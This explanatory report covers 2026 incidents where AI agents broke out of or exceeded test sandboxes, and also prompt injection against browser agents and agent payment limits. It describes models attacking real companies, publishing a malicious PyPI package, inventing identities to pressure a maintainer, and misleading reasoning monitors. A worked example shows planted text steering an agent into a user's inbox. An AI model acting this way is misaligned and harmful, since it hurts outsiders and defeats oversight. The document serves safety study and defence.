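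The early July repair shows why the services inside a sandbox matter. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about but kept a shared service with an internet connection, so the agents needed only one more flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed warnings, which is fair, although the June 27 alert was not exactly missed. Responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way through the network, but the run continued, a decision that better detection would not have fixed.

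OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but they did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened in this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the system would handle behaviour nobody has seen yet.

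### A test environment left online

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for models that had reached the internet from tests meant to be offline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, all in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

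No model had to find an unknown flaw to get out. The package service at OpenAI had become a way out, while the configuration at Irregular was wrong from the start. In both cases, the premise that every route was closed was false, and neither company knew this until the review.

The original search left out some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while it was gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up no other case as serious. Anthropic's follow-up assessment in September covers all four incidents:

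| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | The model recognised that the company was real and continued; in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it eventually lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within about an hour, and the session later timed out |
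| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to quit, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |

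Detection was even slower than at OpenAI, with about seven months passing between the January incident and its discovery. By the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved in the first cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a real website during a supposedly offline test in the same environment at Irregular. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real web address. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website, Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked an outside system after an independent tester's misconfiguration. AI companies use outside testers partly to get an independent check, but when several companies use the same tester, one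 configuration error can affect them all.

### How often models repeat the behaviour

Four incidents are too few for comparing models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, an AI auditor gave each model a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In another simulation, models had ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox.

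| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports the hacking results for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 out of 150 runs. Mythos 5 did worst. Mythos 5.1 did much better, but its 33% rate is still high for a company that runs such tests thousands of times. The two columns also rank the models differently, so a model that leaves one sandbox alone may not behave well in a different exercise.

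The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would attack somebody in normal use. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning also described the situation as fake in some way, which was correct. A model that attacks only what it believes is a simulation would be fairly safe if it could reliably tell simulations from reality, but the original incidents give reason to doubt that it can.

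Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

### Misconfiguration, misalignment or a task with no way out

Misconfiguration is the simplest explanation for the cases at Irregular. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environment had been offline as intended. Misconfiguration explains what happened at OpenAI much less well, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. It also doesn't explain why a model entered a stranger's database once an open connection let it reach one.

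In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The prompt had told the models they were offline, so the company thought it arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

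The evidence for the new view is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run from earlier points and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility more often but took the same kinds of action about as often as before. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

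So the false statement in the prompt was only part of the problem. The model's "real" beliefs are much harder to establish. Anthropic looked for signs of hidden doubt in the model's internal activity but considers the results inconclusive.

Some of OpenAI's evidence for misalignment comes from a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they had no legitimate reason to access, and some were rewarded for it. OpenAI also found that the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing without those protections may be necessary to measure the model's ability, but it makes the model much harder to contain in a sandbox.

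The remaining explanation is that the tasks offered no safe way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 model recognised that its task had become impossible and used a command to end it. Another configuration error stopped the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic tested a working exit on the internal research model by telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when it was restarted from the point where its target disappeared. When it was restarted later, while already considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs. This experiment replayed a single transcript, but an exit is so easy to provide that the case for one hardly needs stronger evidence.

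These explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different fix. A working exit would probably have ended the run in which the target shut down. A closed connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But OpenAI's agents got through a closed connection, so better-behaved models would still be worth having even if every test environment were configured perfectly.

### What the companies changed

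In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow the same new rules it applies internally. Tests run offline by default, connected only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

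Testers can also check that each task can be solved, but this is difficult because the most informative tests of a very capable model are tasks that no model has solved yet. ExploitGym's developers could not always tell which of their tasks were possible. A tester who is unsure can at least give the model a working way to exit the task.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, the model has no rule to follow, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies when the connection is open by mistake. Experiments with Opus 4.7 support this. When researchers restarted the model from points in its attack, it acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of that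 activity was only reading data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Instructions can lose their effect as a run continues, though. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Some runs in these incidents went on for more than a thousand actions, so a boundary stated once at the start is a weak control. A spending cap typed into a prompt has the same weakness.

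OpenAI concentrated on independent layers of protection. It removed the package service from the research sandboxes and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Separate network controls operate at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines, and OpenAI is adding measures to stop a compromised program from changing either. If each layer fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if both layers let traffic through to the same vulnerable service, one flaw in that service defeats both, and the second layer adds almost nothing. OpenAI's new design therefore also covers indirect routes through shared services. Airlock takes the idea of independence further by running the checks on a separate machine.

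Both companies have added live monitoring. Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt most of the attack on Hugging Face. The rule also makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 staff understood what was happening and let the run continue.

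Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the same monitor raised a flag only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. It therefore seems safer to check transcripts both with and without the reasoning than to rely on one check. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

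Outsiders can do little to verify any of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators similar access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have. It recommends that the evaluators work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. If evaluators had been at OpenAI in June, they could have asked why a run was still going after it had triggered a security alert. They would have needed some authority, or somebody to report to, for the question to have any effect.

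The new controls have raised computing costs and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI did so partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might pose a critical cybersecurity risk. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some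 were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

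## Keeping agents off the live web and out of logged-in browsers

The agents in those tests got out through an unknown flaw or a connection left open. An agent that works in a web browser needs neither, because a browser can contact almost any site. If the browser belongs to the user, it is probably also logged in to several of them.

### What an agent inherits from a logged-in browser

When the traveller logs in to an airline's site, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request so that the site can link those requests to the traveller. Until the session ends, whoever controls the browser can act as the traveller, usually without entering the password or a login code again.

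An agent in that browser therefore inherits the traveller's authority on every site with an active session, whether or not the task requires it. This session inheritance removes much of the protection a credential broker provides, since an agent doesn't need a password to use an account that is already open.

Browsers do keep websites apart. Under the same-origin policy, code from one site cannot read another site's pages, so a fare-comparison site cannot look into an email tab. But the policy restricts code supplied by websites, not the user, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. The agent can do the same. Suppose the traveller asks for the Boston to Chicago flight while logged in to an email account and the airline:

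1. The agent opens the fare-comparison site. Someone has planted text among the reviews, telling AI agents that every booking requires them to forward the airline's latest email to a "verification desk".
2. The model takes this for part of the task and asks to open the traveller's email.
3. The browser attaches the session cookie, and the email service shows the inbox as it would for the traveller.
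4. The agent forwards the message. If it contains a login code or a booking reference, the attacker may be able to enter the airline account or change the ticket.

Nobody stole a password, and no website's code read another site's page. An allowlist might not have helped, because the agent had a good reason to visit the email site, where the confirmation would arrive. There is little evidence on how often such attacks work. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that existing prompt injection attacks mostly target individual pages, and that none of the research on them explicitly studies violations of the same-origin policy.

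### From replica websites to the user's own browser

There are several ways to separate an agent from the live web or from the user's accounts. From strictest to loosest, they are:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Replica websites: working copies on a private network | Any effect on real sites or people | Real bookings, current prices and anything the copy lacks |
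| Stored pages: saved copies of real pages | Any effect on real sites or people | Filling in forms, and anything newer than the copy |
| Read-only access to live pages | Most purchases, posts and messages | Booking, logging in and some searches |
| Logged-out browser | Use of the user's existing accounts | Email, loyalty accounts and most personal errands |
| Separate profile, logged in only to listed sites | Misuse of sessions on other sites | Tasks that turn out to need an unlisted site |
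| The user's logged-in browser, with confirmation before consequential actions | Harmful actions that the user notices and rejects | Long tasks with nobody watching |

Replica websites and stored pages protect outsiders equally well, as long as the agent can't escape the sandbox. An agent can complete a booking on a replica but not on a stored page, which doesn't respond to input. Testers usually write a replica's contents themselves, whereas a stored page may contain text that a real attacker planted.

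Read-only access is harder to enforce than it sounds. Browsers label each request with a method, normally GET to ask for a page and POST to submit something. A proxy that can read the traffic could allow GET requests and block POST requests, but it would miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones, because some sites make changes in response to GET requests and others use POST for ordinary searches.

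Reading a web page can also leak data, because the requested address can contain information. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic limits this risk in Claude's chat product. Claude has access to private information from past conversations, so its page-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a loophole. Dividing the work between two sandboxes avoids the problem, because the sandbox that reads arbitrary pages has no private information to leak.

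An agent in a logged-out browser can still change things, since many forms don't require an account, and it may be able to create an account. A separate profile, which has its own cookies and saved passwords, is probably the best compromise for most errands. For the flight, the profile could be logged in to the airline only. The traveller would have to forward any login code by hand, but planted text could no longer send the agent into the inbox.

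Confirmation is the weakest of these controls because it depends on the user's attention, and Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. It works better if the browser asks rarely and shows the actual recipient and amount rather than the model's description of the action, because a hijacked model may describe a fraudulent payment as a booking fee.

### Replacing live search with a news archive

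*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) tested how well agents could forecast 330 real events whose outcomes became known between January 1 and March 28, 2026. Agents with live search could have looked up the answers, and the researchers found that the date filters of commercial search services were unreliable. They therefore replaced live search with an offline archive of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, each with a reliable date.

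The simulation starts on December 24, 2025, with about 7.12 million articles available. An agent searches them, gives probabilities for the outcomes of questions it chooses, and then issues a command to advance to the next day. The software adds that day's articles and the answers to any questions that have been settled. About 244,000 new articles arrive over the 88 simulated days. The sandbox disables web search and commands that fetch pages, and it prevents the agent from opening folders with later dates, to keep out information from the future.

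The archive was realistic enough to distinguish the models clearly. GPT 5.5 did best, with 25% accuracy, while several others scored worse than they would have by making no predictions. Some of the questions had markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. GPT 5.5's forecasts moved with the market on several of these questions and occasionally ahead of it, but were much worse on others. This suggests the archive contained much of the news that bettors were reacting to.

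Goel and colleagues used an archive mainly to make their test fair, but it also kept agents away from real websites. They acknowledge that live deployments are the most realistic, but also slow and expensive, potentially unsafe, and impossible to repeat exactly for each model. With the archive, they could change the search tool or the agent's memory and run the same three months again.

This works because forecasting only requires reading, and an agent's predictions don't change the events it forecasts. Stored pages aren't enough to test an agent that books flights, because they can show last week's fare but can't reproduce seats selling out or a card being charged. Testing those steps offline would require a replica of the booking system.

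### How often prompt injection works

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a prompt injection benchmark built mostly from real attacks, whereas most others use attacks that researchers invented. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. The team started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and automatic checks flagged about 1.09 million different pages as suspicious. Three AI models then judged each flagged page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that were judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six. These make up 5.3% of the pages already flagged as suspicious, so the figure doesn't show how common injections are on the web.

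After further checks and rewriting to protect privacy, the benchmark contained 32,187 of these real injections and 6,488 from an earlier collection. Each attacked page has an otherwise identical copy without the injection.

When the researchers replayed injections unchanged, the attacks succeeded in only a few percent of tasks. They then built a program that ran the target agent in a sandbox, checked whether the injection had achieved its goal, and if not, worked out why, revised it and tried again. The average success rate across agents rose to 78.79%, and the highest was 95.41%. The rate for unchanged injections is a fair estimate for text that somebody scatters across the web in the hope of catching any agent. A patient attacker with access to the same product could get closer to the higher rates, although the program could examine the agent's steps in more detail than some products allow.

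A common defence is a detector that reads each page before the agent does. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models as detectors and trained a small one of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard. These are some of the results for pages in HTML, the code in which web pages are written. The last column follows from the accuracy figures they report:

| Detector | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Injections missed (approximate) |
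|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 2% |

If errors on different pages were independent, a booking that involved 20 clean pages would trigger at least one false alarm about 95% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and about 24% with BrowseSafe-Guard. When BrowseSafe-Guard read the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it wrongly flagged 7.4% of them, so the chance of a false alarm during the booking would rise to about 79%. BrowseSafe-Guard's advantage may also be smaller on new attacks, because its training data came from the same collection as the test data.

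Asking the agent to spot injections is not a good substitute for a separate detector. Chen and colleagues found that some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

Warnings in the prompt are even easier to add, but they did little in an experiment in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). The researchers showed pop-ups with planted instructions to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without an effective defence, the agent attempted the attacker's task in 98.8% of runs and completed it in 35.1%. Under three different warnings, it still attempted the task in at least 97.1% of runs and completed it in 35.1% to 38.0%. A more capable agent might complete more of the tasks it attempts, so the lower completion rates are not necessarily reassuring. With the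 paper's own attack pages, the completion rate ranged from 15.9% to 88.7% depending on the defence, so a result against one set of attacks may not carry over to another.

None of these defences stops every attack, so it matters what the agent can reach when one succeeds. The same injection might lead an agent to recommend a bad fare if its browser is logged out, or to forward a login code if it is logged in.

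### Permission to reach a site and permission to change it

Two other disclosures in 2026 involved no attacker, and the agents didn't have to break out of a sandbox because the testers had given them web access on purpose.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

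In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files attached. In behaviour that resembled the message board at OpenAI, one agent left public offers to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

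AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on July 25. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. But the assumption that agents would use the internet only to get tools proved wrong. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid other uses or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

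Permission to access a site can be separated from permission to change things on it. AISI granted both, though the task mostly needed the first. If agents had been able to download files but not submit anything, the fake accounts, the code change and the messages would probably all have failed. A list of approved sites would have been less effective, because a site that hosts useful tools may also let visitors open accounts and contact other users.

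The second disclosure came on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's behaviour on real websites and servers into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
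- getting around limits on its own page-fetching tool

The false tip to Philadelphia police shows how little access an agent needs to cause trouble. The police page was public and its form accepted submissions from strangers, so keeping the agent logged out, as its instructions already required, offered no protection. Officers later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and according to Fortune it had never reached them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on October 7, which was 81 days after the submission. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. An agent told to fill in a form but not send it is one click away from the mistake, so a browser that blocked the final request would be safer.

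The restricted-data cases show that a read-only rule isn't enough either. An agent can get around a fee and read a document without permission while changing nothing on the site. A complete rule for a site would need to state which pages the agent may read as well as what it may submit.

Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems fair for the police tip, but only because it was marked as spam. The other cases are harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

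Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This removes the kind of access that led to the false tip. It does not cover customers' agents, which still need the live web to do their work. It also would not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, the source of some of the cases.

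### Whether tests need the live web

Cutting agents off from the web makes tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and a test without it could make a dangerous model look safe. Real websites also change and break in ways that are hard to reproduce in a replica. Under Singh and colleagues' rule about the weakest evidence, good results on replicas do little to support a claim about real sites.

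But much of this realism doesn't require an open connection. AISI's agents needed the internet for tools, which testers could supply in advance. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its hacking exercises. Researchers can also use stored copies of real content. BrowseSafe++ preserves real injections, and *FutureSim* preserves three months of real news. Both let researchers give every model the same material, which is difficult on the live web because it changes between runs.

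Models may also behave differently when they suspect a simulation. This is a real problem for offline tests, but live access doesn't necessarily solve it, because the model may still not believe that the harm it causes is real. AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, and Mythos 5 kept attacking after Anthropic had added signs that the internet was real.

Some questions need the live web, such as whether an agent can finish a booking when an airline changes its site halfway through. Anthropic allows exceptions to its offline rule for hacking tests of unreleased models, and works with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. That condition is sensible, but it protects outsiders only if the monitor stops the agent before it submits the form. Testers could also ask for permission.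 The software maintainer and the Philadelphia police never agreed to take part in an experiment, but an airline might well let agents practise on a few bookings that it could cancel afterwards.

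## Limiting what an agent can spend

An airline that lets agents practise on real bookings can cancel the tickets afterwards, but somebody still has to decide what the agents may pay with. Payment isolation limits the money an agent can reach, much as egress control limits the addresses it can contact. It comes in degrees:

| Level | What the agent can spend | Most it can lose | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
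| No access to money | Nothing | Nothing | Comparing fares and filling a cart for a person to pay |
| Test money | Tokens with no market value | The tokens | Rehearsing a purchase |
| Closed agent economy | Credits that only agents accept | The credits, and anything they can be exchanged for | Trading with other agents, for instance over computing time |
| Prepaid balance | Real money loaded in advance | The balance and any automatic top-up | Small purchases from many sellers |
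| Scoped token | A set amount, for a set recipient or period | The token's limit | One planned purchase |
| Full card or account | Whatever the principal could spend | The credit limit or balance | Nearly anything |

The levels run from no access to the principal's money to full access, but a higher level isn't always more dangerous. A token for one $300 payment to one airline is safer than a prepaid card with $300 on it that any seller will accept. Each level also describes a particular deployment, not a product. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

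A spending limit helps only if the agent cannot get at other money, as OpenAI's agent could in the Sepolia incident. Agent wallets, which hold funds for an agent to spend, differ in who controls the private key. If the agent has the key, only the balance limits its spending. If a separate service has the key and signs only payments that fit a policy, the limits can also cover recipients, amounts and dates.

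### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An intentional economy is designed deliberately, perhaps as a safe experiment, while an emergent one grows out of the ordinary adoption of agents. An impermeable economy is sealed off from the human economy. In a permeable one, agents trade with people and ordinary businesses, so a crisis in either economy can spread to the other.

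The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that a large and permeable agent economy will arise by default. A fully sealed one would be useless, because people want agents to obtain things from the outside world, such as a seat on a plane. No single company could seal the economy anyway. If one company kept its agents on play money while its competitors' agents used bank cards, the economy as a whole would still be permeable. Companies would have to coordinate to seal it, because any of them can open it without the others' agreement.

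This prediction has held up well so far. The main payment schemes of 2026 connect agents to cards or to stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. None is meant to keep agents' money separate from everyone else's.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a failure among agents could spread to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a market collapse faster than people could react. They suggest, among other things, a currency reserved for agents, with some human oversight when agents exchange it for ordinary money. An exchange that paid out at most $1,000 a day would limit how fast a failure among the agents could drain real money, although the agents' currency could still lose its value for anyone holding it. A single traveller's agent is useful because the economy is permeable,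 meaning the agent can buy things with ordinary money, so the practical question is how to limit each purchase.

### Buying the flight with a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, has the most explicit answer. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase in which the user gives permission and then leaves. For the flight to Chicago, it would go roughly like this:

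1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which state conditions and not a finished purchase. The checkout mandate covers what to buy: one seat from Boston to Chicago next Friday. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $300, a list of acceptable airlines and an expiry time.
2. A confirmation screen shows the terms to the traveller, checks a fingerprint or similar proof, and signs both mandates. AP2 calls this screen the trusted surface and does not allow a language model to run it. The mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key.
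3. The agent chooses a $280 fare. The airline signs a checkout record with the flight and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. Both contain the fingerprint of the airline's checkout record, which ties the payment to the ticket.
5. The credential provider, such as the wallet company that holds the card details, checks the signatures and the payment limits. It then issues a token for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
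6. The airline checks the checkout mandates against its own record and against the traveller's conditions.
7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and sends the charge to the traveller's bank.
8. The bank approves or declines the charge. It can also ask the traveller to confirm it.
9. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

The bank's decision is much the same as for any other card payment, though the request may include a signal that an agent made the purchase. The new checks mostly happen earlier, and each one catches a different error:

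| What goes wrong | Who could stop it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fare is $340 | Credential provider or network | The $300 maximum |
| The payment goes to a stranger | Credential provider or network | A list of allowed payees |
| The airline raises the price after the agent signs | Payment processor | The checkout fingerprint |
| The agent buys a second ticket | Credential provider | A record of earlier payments |
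| The flight is on the wrong Friday | Airline | A date condition that its software can read |
| The agent pays $280 when a suitable flight costs $180 | Nobody | |

Some of these checks may be missing in practice. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets developers define new conditions, but each one needs a data format and an exact evaluation rule, which are easy to write for "next Friday" but not for "a convenient flight". A payee list that names a marketplace may cover every seller on it, much as an allowlist entry covers every function at an address.

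In AP2's other mode, the traveller stays and approves the final checkout. The traveller could then notice the wrong date, but would lose some of the convenience of using an agent. An airline that is unsure about an order can also switch to this mode by asking the traveller to come back and approve it.

### Four payment schemes compared

AP2 is one of several schemes, and they put the spending limit in different places:

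| Scheme | Current version | What the seller receives | Where the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | v0.2, April 2026 | A payment token and signed mandates | In the mandates |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Specification of April 17, 2026 | A token for one seller | In the token |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Verifiable Intent, its evidence record, is at v0.1 | A card token marked as an agent's, and the customer's ID token | With the card issuer, which can apply rules for agents |
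| x402 | V2 | A stablecoin payment, in the usual case | In the agent's wallet or software |

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes the protocol of that name, which Stripe built with OpenAI and Meta. As OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes it, the buyer selects a product in ChatGPT, and OpenAI uses that selection to set a maximum charge and an expiry time. The merchant's payment processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. Stripe's *Shared payment tokens* were the first to work this way, and they never reveal the card number. The buyer has to trust OpenAI to set the limit correctly, whereas under AP2 the buyer approves the limits on a separate screen. That difference can shrink, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to run the screen and sign with its own key.

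The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) has outlasted ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the product it launched with. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that Instant Checkout closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on the online shop platform Shopify had adopted it.

Mastercard Agent Pay works through the existing card network. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, says agents cannot use cards that customers have stored with a shop, even after logging in to a customer's account. They have to pay with an agentic token, which lets the card issuer see that an agent is making the purchase. This would block one way for an agent in a logged-in browser to spend money. But it depends on the shop recognising the agent, for instance from a signed web request. A shop that mistakes the agent for the customer may charge the stored card.

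Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records who authorised a purchase, what they asked for and what happened. It works with AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, and Mastercard contributed to the same project. The schemes therefore compete less than they appear to in the table, and a single purchase could use parts of several.

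The fourth scheme, x402, came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Its name refers to "402 Payment Required", a web status code that sites had rarely used. According to Stellar, the foundation behind a blockchain payment network, an agent asks a website for something, the site replies with a price, the agent authorises a stablecoin payment, and the site delivers. The agent needs no account or subscription. Particle.news' *Coinbase Launches x402 V2 to Bridge AI Payments* reports that the second version adds support for bank transfers and cards, and for sessions in which a returning agent doesn't have to pay on the blockchain each time.

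According to slides from a conference talk, OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), x402 handled 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million in 30 days. The average payment was about 32 cents, so people are mostly using it for purchases much smaller than flights. The slides put the agent's budget and expiry time in a policy around the payment loop. A website that receives a valid payment has no obvious way to tell whether the agent has gone over its budget.

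### What 1,000 agents could lose

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a single-use token for $50. Together they can spend at most $50,000, however they behave, as long as the token issuer enforces the limits and the agents have no other money.

A shared cap for each principal can lower the total possible loss. If a principal has m agents with a limit of L each and a shared cap of C, the most that principal can lose is the smaller of m × L and C. For example, suppose 100 principals each have ten agents with a limit of $50 per agent. A shared cap of $200 reduces each principal's maximum loss from $500 to $200, and the total from $50,000 to $20,000. If all 1,000 agents belong to one company with a $5,000 cap, the total is at most $5,000.

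| Limits | Most that 1,000 agents can spend |
|---|---|
| One single-use $50 token each | $50,000 |
| The same, with $200 per principal and ten agents per principal | $20,000 |
| The same, with one principal and a $5,000 cap | $5,000 |
| A new $50 token each day for a week | $350,000 |
| $50 per payment, 20 payments each, no cumulative limit | $1,000,000 |

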